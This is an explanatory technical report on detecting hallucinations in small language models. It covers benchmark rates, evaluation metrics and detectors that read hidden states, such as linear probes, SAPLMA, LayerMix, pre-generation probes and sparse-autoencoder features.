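# Detecting hallucinated or anomalous outputs from small language models using latent-space features

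## Small language models, hallucinations and hidden states

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. A hallucination is a fluent output that is factually false or that the text supplied to the model does not support. Hallucination detection is the task of identifying such outputs, ideally before anyone relies on them. Some detectors use the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, without looking up any facts. They are based on the theory that recalling a fact and making one up are measurably different computations. This approach suits small language models in particular because people can usually download them and inspect everything inside.

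There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. Here the term means a model with up to about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models with 7 to 32 billion. A finding about "small models" in one paper may therefore concern models about twenty times the size of those in another.

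People choose small models because they are cheap to run, respond quickly and can work on a phone or laptop without sending the user's text anywhere. Apple's on-device model, for example, has about 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) focuses on privacy and low latency. Ricco and colleagues give another reason, which is that small models are easy to adapt to one specialised field. They also warn that a single fabricated answer can spread when software feeds one output into the next step.

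### From question to answer

Take the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of", an example from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, Gemma-3-1B has 26 and Qwen3-1.7B has 28. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds its result to the vector that came in:

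$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta_t^{(\ell)}$ is that layer's contribution. A hidden state typically has a thousand or more coordinates, and even a ten-token prompt in a 16-layer model produces 160 hidden states.

Cheang and colleagues, who build on earlier work by Geva and others, describe what the layers do with a sentence like this one. Early layers enrich the vectors at "Barack Obama" with attributes of the man. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to the last token, "of". The upper layers then extract the attribute that the sentence calls for. A final step converts the last hidden state at "of" into a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

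$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the token that begins "Honolulu" has the highest probability, the simplest procedure (greedy decoding) picks it, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a stop token. Every new token gets its own column of hidden states, so a detector can use the hidden states from the question, the answer, or both.

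A token probability is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next, not of whether the finished statement is true. The whole distribution is often summarized by its entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is close to zero when one token takes nearly all the probability. Even models of similar size differ a lot in how much probability they give the chosen token. When Adeseye and colleagues ran four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible falsehoods, this probability averaged 0.81 in Gemma-3-1B and 0.97 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The hidden-state vectors differed far more in length, averaging about 13 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 6,420 in Gemma-3-1B. This difference reflects design choices rather than confidence, so a cutoff on raw length that works for one model is meaningless for another.

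### How often small models hallucinate

Small language models often hallucinate, but the rate depends heavily on how often the model refuses to answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and recorded both refusals and errors. The last column below is calculated from the first two.

| Model | Refused to answer | Wrong, of the questions answered | Wrong, of all questions |
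| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | about 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | about 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | about 73% |
| GPT-4o (a large model of 2024) | 4.1% | 45.2% | about 43% |

Llama-3.1-8B answered only 9% of all the questions correctly, against 53% for GPT-4o, although it looks nearly as reliable in the middle column.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a different denominator. They divide the wrong answers by everything the model did not get right, refusals included:

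$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where $i$ counts incorrect answers, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions. The choice matters a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking firm behind that test, reported in September that MiniCPM5-2B, a model of 2.6 billion parameters, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right. Its published scores imply that about 20% were wrong. On the firm's definition that is a hallucination rate of 22%. On the *HalluLens* definition, which counts only attempted questions, the same answers give a rate of roughly 70%.

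A model can top such a ranking by abstaining. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, 1%, and it declines the great majority of the questions. The benchmark's main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives a range of −70 to −89 for other models under 2 billion parameters, which guess instead of abstaining. A score of −89 means at least 89 wrong answers in every 100 questions.

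Larger models hallucinate less, though the improvement is uneven. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models of 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the person or thing in question 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models, but errors in the finer details fell much less. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested requests for code that cannot exist. When the request was theoretically impossible, the hallucination rate was 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters, 49% for those between 14 and 32 billion, and 32% for those of 80 billion or more. When the request named a plausible but non-existent software package, only one of the large models did substantially better. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 did much worse than larger models in all four languages tested, but a 14-billion model beat a 70-billion one in German.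 The multilingual results come from an automatic detector, so they also reflect its errors.

Small language models can hallucinate even when they are given the source text. *SEER* (2025) required models to copy the words in a passage that express an emotion. In one basic version of the task, 16.3% of the spans from Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 15.2% of those from Llama-3.1-8B did not appear in the passage.

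### False, unsupported and unusual

The rates above combine two kinds of error. A wrong answer to a Wikipedia question conflicts with the facts, while a miscopied span conflicts with a supplied text. An output can have one error without the other. Bang and colleagues describe a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, a model answers "Paris", which is factually correct but unsupported by the text. Alansari and Luqman (2025) give a milder example in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That detail may well be correct, but it does not appear in the reference text.

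Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. By this definition, a model trained only on data up to 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games host is out of date but has not hallucinated. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a broader definition that includes any factually incorrect content. Most work on detectors follows the broader definition because its labels record whether an output is correct.

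An anomalous output is one whose internal features lie far from those of known good outputs. This distance describes the model's computation and does not establish whether the output is true.

A false answer can produce hidden states that look ordinary. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" through the same internal process that gives the correct answer to where he studied. Cheang and colleagues tested how much this matters using 12,293 factual prompts put to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning that it drew on what the model had stored about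 the subject. Otherwise they classed it as "unassociated", closer to a blind guess. On Llama-3-8B, detectors scored an AUROC (a scale, explained below, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones.

Part of that resemblance comes from the sorting rule, which relied on attention. But the hidden states at the subject's name, which the rule did not use, show the same pattern. Their length was about equal for associated errors and correct answers, and up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but closer to 30% for the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, which are presumably the subjects people ask about most.

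The reverse case is a lucky guess. In the same paper, a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", although it has no information about her. If a Brenda Johnston really was born there, the answer would be true, but the hidden states would still look like those of a guess. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found a version of this in model outputs. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, they selected questions that models of 7 to 27 billion parameters consistently answer correctly, and many of the correct answers still had low certainty. They measured certainty from token probabilities and repeated answers, so the result does not show directly that the hidden states were unusual.

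### What a detector can read

Hallucination detectors differ in how much access to the model they need, and those that need the least use only text. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, ranks models by having each one summarise more than 7,700 articles. Its detector takes only the article and the summary as input. Other text-only methods involve asking a model the same question many times and comparing the answers. Ricco and colleagues do this by passing each answer through a separate sentence encoder and measuring distances between the resulting vectors. Because the vectors come from the encoder rather than from the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers, the method works on any model that returns text.

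Token probabilities can also help detect hallucinations, but only some commercial services return them. Where they are available, using them adds almost no computation, but they miss confident errors. Simhi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions it had shown it could answer, and found that about a fifth of its hallucinations began with a token whose probability was 0.9 or higher.

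Recording hidden states requires access to the model itself. A provider that hosts a closed model returns text, perhaps with probabilities, but keeps the hidden states on its servers. With open weights (parameter files that anyone may download), the user runs the computation and can record any part of it. Adeseye and colleagues did this on a machine with 8 GB of graphics memory. Their script runs the whole prompt through the model once and stores the hidden states of every layer, then generates up to 1,000 tokens one at a time, storing the hidden states again at each step. A detector built on such records may be a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the language model stays fixed, or it may simply compute a distance or a variance. Any quantity computed from hidden states in these ways is called a latent feature.

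### Labels and scores

Training or testing a detector requires answers labelled as hallucinated or not. The easiest way to label them is to match each answer against a reference, which works for names and dates but fails on paraphrases. People can label the answers instead. Two researchers did this for all the TruthfulQA responses in the study by Adeseye and colleagues, agreeing on 88% and settling the rest by discussion. At larger scale, a second language model usually acts as judge. Bang and colleagues report that their judge was 95.56% accurate on correctness. Ricco and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label responses, and its labels matched the human consensus on 87.9% of a sample of 1,000. A detector that reproduced those labels perfectly would still differ from human judgement on about one answer in eight. Some benchmarks also let a classifier score well from the wording alone.

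The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct answers' scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, so the AUROC is about 0.78.

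AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, but a detector in use needs one to decide which answers to flag. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are. With a cutoff of 0.5 in the example above, the detector flags the answers scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and all three measures equal 0.67. If the cutoff drops to 0.35, the detector also flags the hallucinated answer scored 0.4, which raises precision to 0.75, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.86. AUROC stays the same because the detector's scores have not changed.

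F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are, and with small models they can be very common. In *HalluLens*, Mistral-7B was wrong on 81% of the questions it answered. A detector that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.81, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.90, but an AUROC of 0.5.

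## Classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe is trained on labelled answers to recognise hallucinations. It takes a hidden state as input and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. Probes can be tiny compared with the language model. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, so a logistic regression on one hidden state has 3,585 parameters, compared with the model's 7 billion.

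### Training a probe

The training data for a probe comes from questions with reference answers. The model answers each question, and a judge marks each answer as correct or hallucinated. Some questions then go into a test set. If the model gave several answers to each question, all the answers to a given question must stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the probe can learn which questions the model gets wrong and recognise them at test time. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) points out that the released code of HARP, a competing detector, splits by answer and so allows this.

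The researcher then runs the question and answer through the model and stores the hidden state of each token at each layer. Logistic regression needs a single vector of fixed length, so the researcher has to choose a layer and either use one token's hidden state or combine the hidden states of several tokens.

Middle layers usually work best. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained a probe on every layer of three models. The best layer was between 12 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, between 14 and 16 in Mistral-7B, and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three datasets, the AUROC was 0.918 for the last layer, 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.952 for the best layer. The figure for the best layer is slightly inflated because the researchers chose that layer by comparing results. Choosing the layer on training data alone is safer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025)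 did something similar. It compared four layers of Llama-3.2-1B on the original statements, then used the best one for all the reworded versions.

The simplest way to combine the tokens' vectors is to keep only the last one, since attention lets it draw on all the earlier tokens. The alternatives are to average the vectors over all tokens, take the largest value of each coordinate, or learn a weight for each token. Averaging can dilute an error in a long answer, because a wrong date that takes up one of 40 tokens contributes only a fortieth of the result. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun et al., 2026) compared these options on the tokens of trivia questions. The last token beat the average and the maximum by 1 to 2 AUROC points, and a small network with learned weights gained another 0.8 points.

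The coordinates of the chosen vector $h$ can differ greatly in scale, so the next step is to standardise each one:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ over the training answers only. Logistic regression then gives each coordinate a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

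Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. The first part punishes confident mistakes. The second part, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, which matters when there are about 4,000 of them and only a few thousand answers. On the instruction-tuned versions of their three models, Lee and colleagues raised the average AUROC of the best-layer probe from 0.935 to 0.957 just by strengthening this penalty. With 200 labelled examples or fewer, a probe restricted to three directions did better than one with access to every coordinate. By 500 examples the order had reversed.

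The last step is to choose a threshold, which should be based on answers not used in training. Small differences in AUROC can matter. At a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations, an increase in AUROC from 0.941 to 0.954 removed 15 to 20% of the false alarms.

### The first truthfulness probe

The approach goes back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Its method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), uses a small neural network with three hidden layers (256, 128 and 64 units) instead of logistic regression.

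"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a dataset of 6,084 short statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, the true statements came from table entries, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, and the false ones swapped in a value from another row. OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B read the statements, and a classifier network learned to separate true from false using their hidden states on five topics. It was always tested on the sixth, which made the task demanding because facts about atomic numbers, for example, would not help it with animals.

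Accuracy on OPT-6.7B averaged 71% when the network used layer 20 of 32, and 64% with the last layer. It ranged from 61% on statements about animals to 81% on those about cities. Accuracy on Llama-2-7B reached 83%. The same network scored 54% when trained on vectors from BERT, an older text encoder, so the wording alone was a weak indicator of whether a statement was true. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, also gave about 54%. The hidden states therefore held information about truth that the model's own answers did not reflect.

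### How much of the signal is a difference in averages

Later detectors used more elaborate networks that track several layers at once or search for special subspaces. Lee and colleagues tested whether the data justify this complexity. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, dialogue responses from the HaluEval benchmark, and FaithDial, a set of dialogues in which replies should stick to a source. In their "paired-example" setting, the benchmark supplies both factual and hallucinated text, and the model only reads it.

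Their central quantity is the mean shift, the average hidden state of hallucinated examples minus the average of factual ones:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Suppose hidden states had two coordinates, with factual examples at (0,1), (1,3) and (−1,2) and hallucinated ones at (3,2), (2,1) and (4,3). The averages are (0,2) and (3,2), so the shift from factual to hallucinated is (3,0). A cutoff of 1.5 on the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The second coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both classes, so its AUROC is 0.5 (counting ties as half).

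Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and the direction of the shift is a combination of them. The results below are averages over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| The mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| The mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, no penalty | 0.928 |
| All directions, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
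| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The 0.499 follows from the mathematics of the probe and would appear with almost any data. At $w = 0$, the slope of the logistic loss is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. Removing the mean shift makes the averages equal, so the slope there is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the probe gives every example the same score. A curved boundary might still separate two classes with equal averages, but in another experiment in the paper, a neural network given the full hidden states never differed from logistic regression by more than 0.002 AUROC, which is evidence against such a boundary.

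The score of 0.834 is more informative because it shows that one direction, which accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, recovers most of the signal a linear probe can find. The signal is still spread widely over the individual coordinates, since a probe on 100 randomly chosen coordinates scored 0.840.

The remaining gain, from 0.834 to 0.952, comes from directions in which the averages do not differ, which help by cancelling noise. In the two-coordinate example, points with a higher first coordinate tend to have a higher second coordinate within each class, so subtracting some of the second removes part of the variation. The score $4x - 3y$ gives −3, −5 and −10 for the factual points and 6, 5 and 7 for the hallucinated ones. The gap between the closest factual and hallucinated points rises from a third of the distance between the class averages on the first coordinate alone (1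 out of 3) to two thirds on the new score (8 out of 12).

Linear discriminant analysis computes these weights as $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates vary together within a class. With 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has more than 8 million separate entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. A version that pulls the estimate towards a simpler one reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap. This supports the paper's main practical conclusion that most of the difficulty lies in estimating many noisy quantities at once, which a strong penalty handles better than a more complex probe does. On the same hidden states, SAPLMA's network scored 0.919.

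**LayerMix** is the detector that Lee and colleagues built on these results. It has three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on each layer and score it by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the training data and testing on the remaining fifth, five times over.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores. These usually lie next to each other.
3. Retrain a probe on each of the five with all the training data, and average their predictions:

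$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell \in \text{top 5}} f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

The extra work takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. LayerMix averaged 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.928 for CLAP, a probe that learns how to combine layers through attention. The 0.002 gain over the best single layer is negligible, but LayerMix is a sound way to match that layer's accuracy without consulting the test set.

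A more serious limitation is the paired-example setting. In a pilot, the direction learned from supplied text had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied text but 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated itself for the 817 TruthfulQA questions. The mean-shift directions for the two kinds of text were almost perpendicular. A probe for a model's own answers therefore has to be trained on text the model generated.

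The directions also differ between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For two halves of TruthfulQA split by topic, the similarity was 0.85. Lee and colleagues infer that different kinds of hallucination have different geometry. But the two halves also share a format and a writing style, so the gap could come from how the datasets were built instead of the kind of hallucination.

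### Reading the question before an answer exists

A model computes hidden states for the question before it writes anything. If a classifier predicts from these that the answer is likely to be wrong, the software can refuse to answer, look up a source or pass the question to a larger model without first generating a bad answer.

Bhatnagar and colleagues built DRIFT, a detector that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. This report calls it the question probe because another method, which uses changes between layers, is also named DRIFT. The report calls that one the layer-difference probe. To create training labels for the question probe, the model answers each question once, and GPT-4o judges whether the answer matches the reference. A small network of 4 to 30 million parameters then learns to predict GPT-4o's judgment from the question's hidden states at one middle layer. The network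 adds less than 0.1% of the computation needed for a single token and can run while the model starts its answer. A second version also uses the answer.

The tests used three models and four question sets: trivia, real Google searches (NQ-Open), professional multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and questions about named entities (WebQuestions). There were two baselines, semantic entropy and HaloScope. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. HaloScope uses unlabelled answers to identify a subspace related to hallucination.

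| Model and detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B: best baseline | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| question only | 0.821 | 0.799 | 0.712 | 0.808 |
| question and answer | 0.890 | 0.838 | 0.779 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: best baseline | 0.865 | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.807 |
| question only | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.840 |
| question and answer | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
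| Gemma-3-4B: best baseline | 0.765 | 0.858 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| question only | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.747 | 0.796 |
| question and answer | 0.888 | 0.860 | 0.759 | 0.831 |

A probe given only the question beat every baseline in 8 of the 12 settings, including baselines given the answer. A probe that was also given the answer did so in 10. The margins are hard to interpret, partly because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers (about 31,000 for TriviaQA), while neither baseline needs labels. Every method that reads a layer also used whichever layer scored best. Two HaloScope scores are identical to two decimals for Qwen and Gemma, including the 0.858 that beats the question-only probe on NQ-Open in both models, so at least one may be a copying error. The paper's headline gain of 13 points is over HaloScope limited to the question.

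The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 85.7% to 95.6% when the system declined to answer the 40% of questions with the highest predicted risk. The 85.7% figure seems inconsistent with the paper's label counts, which give an accuracy of 56.7% for the same model and dataset.

Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their probe to detect when the model lacks knowledge, but to miss falsehoods the model learned from its training data and reasoning errors that occur only after it starts answering.

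A weakness of the training data is that one answer per question says little about risk. A model may give the right answer as its first choice and still get the question wrong most of the time when it samples. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, therefore sample ten answers at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and train on the fraction that are wrong:

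$$\hat y = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers}}{10}$$

If seven of the ten sampled answers are wrong, the target is 0.7. The usual loss still works because it is lowest when the probe's output equals the target. The fraction is also an unbiased estimate of the true error rate, unlike a label based only on whether the single most likely answer is wrong.

Their second change concerns pooling. The probe learns a vector $q$ that determines how much each question token counts:

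$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}, \qquad \bar h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as before. If $q$ were zero, every token would count equally and $\bar h$ would be the plain average.

The experiments covered five models, from Gemma-4-E2B to Qwen3.5-9B, and three question sets: SQuAD, Natural Questions, and HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts). The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

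| Detector (before the answer, unless noted) | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over tokens, right/wrong labels | 0.586 | 0.634 | 0.566 |
| Learned weights, right/wrong labels | 0.770 | 0.690 | 0.581 |
| Learned weights, error-rate targets | 0.802 | 0.712 | 0.588 |
| Same detector after the answer | 0.833 | 0.744 | 0.727 |

Over all 15 combinations of model and dataset, learned pooling weights added 8.6 AUROC points on average, and error-rate targets added another 2.7. For two models on HotpotQA, the scores with and without error-rate targets match to two decimals, which is odd for separately trained probes. The gap in the last column makes sense because, when an answer depends on several steps, much of the risk arises during those steps. Miftakhova and Zaytsev note that a probe trained at temperature 1 may be inaccurate when the deployed model samples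 differently.

### Reading across the layers and tokens of an answer

After the model generates an answer, a detector can use many hidden-state vectors instead of one, but the full set is hard to use because it is very large and its size varies with the length of the answer.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, reduce each token to a few numbers. Their method, SIVR (Sequential Internal Variance Representation), rests on the assumption that uncertainty affects how much a token's hidden state varies from layer to layer. For each token $t$, it records the entropy of the next-token probabilities and two measures of spread:

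$$v_t = \log\det(\Sigma_t + \varepsilon I), \qquad c_t = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_t^{(\ell)}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The first number measures the overall spread of the layer vectors, whose covariance is $\Sigma_t$. The determinant of $\Sigma_t$ alone would be zero because there are far fewer layers than coordinates, and the small term $\varepsilon I$ prevents this. The second, circular variance, compares only the vectors' directions. It is 0 when all layers point the same way, about 0.29 for two perpendicular vectors and 1 for two opposite ones. A small transformer network processes all three numbers token by token, together with ten coordinates that summarise the hidden states.

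Keeping the order of tokens lets the detector pick up a local disturbance. For example, in the false statement "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the spread jumps at "Portugal", and averaging over the sentence would blur that jump.

The main experiments covered Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B on general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and common sense. Srey and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.795 for SIVR across all models and tasks, compared with 0.764 for the strongest baseline, TAD, which learns from attention weights and token probabilities. SIVR outperformed SAPLMA by between 4 and 5 points on each model. Its results varied widely by task, from 0.87 to 0.89 on TriviaQA to 0.51 with the 3B model and 0.56 with Ministral on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On average, a cutoff that catches 95% of hallucinations also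 flags 57% of correct answers.

On Ministral-8B, the two measures of spread alone reached 0.713. Adding entropy, which is computed from the output rather than the hidden states, raised this to 0.763. These three numbers per token did about as well as the full hidden states (0.755), which contain thousands. Combining all the features gave 0.781.

Sharma and colleagues keep more of the record and compress it. Their method, LOTUS, takes layers 15 to 23 and summarises each coordinate over all tokens of the answer. It records the maximum, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. This removes the dependence on answer length. Each summary is then a table $X$ with one row per layer and one column per coordinate, which LOTUS shrinks from both sides:

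$$G = U_L^{\top} X\, U_F$$

Here $U_L$ combines the layers into a few mixtures, and $U_F$ does the same for the coordinates. Both are chosen to preserve as much variation as possible. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduces the table of maxima from 9 by 3,584 to 5 by 64. The three reduced summaries together contain 896 numbers per answer. Only the final classifier, a random forest of 200 decision trees, uses labels.

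LOTUS was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten answers to each question from four datasets. It scored between 0.79 and 0.92. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, it scored higher than HARP, which reads the last layer, by 7.1 points on average. The results were closer for ACT-ViT, which treats the layers and tokens as an image and applies an image-recognition network. LOTUS scored higher than ACT-ViT in six of the eight combinations, though by under 0.2 points in two of them, and ACT-ViT scored higher on TriviaQA with both models. The average difference was about 1 point. LOTUS needs less storage, roughly 30 GB for the TriviaQA answers compared with more than 100 GB.

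Two further results suggest that the decomposition itself adds little accuracy. With full training data, ordinary principal component analysis to the same number of features came within 0.8 points of LOTUS in every comparison. For Qwen on TyDiQA, single layers from the chosen range averaged 0.868, compared with 0.879 for the complete method. LayerMix similarly gained little over one good layer. LOTUS showed a clearer benefit with few labels. On Llama with TruthfulQA, it led principal component analysis by 2.7 to 4.0 points when training used between 5% and 50% of the questions.

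Ordinary AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a detector can do well by identifying hard questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore also compute an AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, this lowered LOTUS's score from 0.878 to 0.821 and HARP's from 0.775 to 0.678. A detector that uses only the question would score exactly 0.5 on this second AUROC, because it gives every answer to a question the same score. It can flag risky questions but cannot help choose among the answers.

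### Reading sparse features

An individual coordinate of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, since the model packs many concepts into the same few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack them. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a small selection of a very large set of features:

$$h \approx \sum_i s_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $s_i$ its strength, which is zero for nearly all features. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used publicly available autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, a model slightly above the size limit used here. These have 131,072 features per layer, of which about 30 are active at a time.

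HalluSAE first looks for the layers where hallucinated and factual examples diverge. It measures how far each example lies from the average factual one and compares the two groups. The gap stayed near zero up to layer 22 and then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. Within that range, HalluSAE ranks features by how strongly they favour the wrong answer's token over the right one:

$$C_i = s_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

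where $u$ is the vector that the model uses to score a given token at the output. The 100 features with the highest average go into a logistic regression. The ranking requires knowing the right answer, so it takes place on training data. Afterwards the detector needs only the feature strengths.

On 360 test examples from HaluEval, the method's AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.844 for HaloScope and 0.791 for SAPLMA. On 4,000 TriviaQA examples, without retraining, it was 0.804, compared with 0.789 for HaloScope and 0.643 for SAPLMA. Its lead over HaloScope shrank from 8.5 points to 1.5. Ranking the features matters, since 100 random features from the same layers scored 0.76 on HaluEval. The choice of layers matters less, because 420 features from all 42 layers scored 0.91. All the results come from one model.

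Unlike weights on ordinary coordinates, sparse features can show what kind of error the detector has found. One feature was most active on examples where the wrong answer was the year 1993. Another responded to swaps between related people, such as Tesla and Edison.

### Information present and information used

Chen and colleagues did not change their features to see whether the answers changed, so their claim that these features cause hallucination has not been tested directly. Their score only estimates how a feature would push the output if nothing else intervened. The same caution applies to every probe, because a high AUROC shows that a classifier can recover the label from the hidden state but does not show that the model uses that information to generate its answer.

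SAPLMA reads the hidden state at the last token of a finished statement, after the model has already chosen any word that made the statement false. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a model that has written "Pluto is the" may well continue with "smallest", because Pluto was once the smallest planet. After that word, there are few true ways to finish the sentence. The hidden state at the end may reflect the error, but it cannot have influenced the choice of "smallest" several tokens earlier.

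A probe can also predict errors by detecting something that merely correlates with them. For example, if a model makes more mistakes about obscure people and its hidden states encode how common a name is, a probe that detects rare names will predict mistakes quite well, even if the model computes nothing about truth. Lee and colleagues tested one such shortcut, text length, which alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. They also trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which scored 0.5, as expected. These controls rule out two explanations, but many others remain possible.

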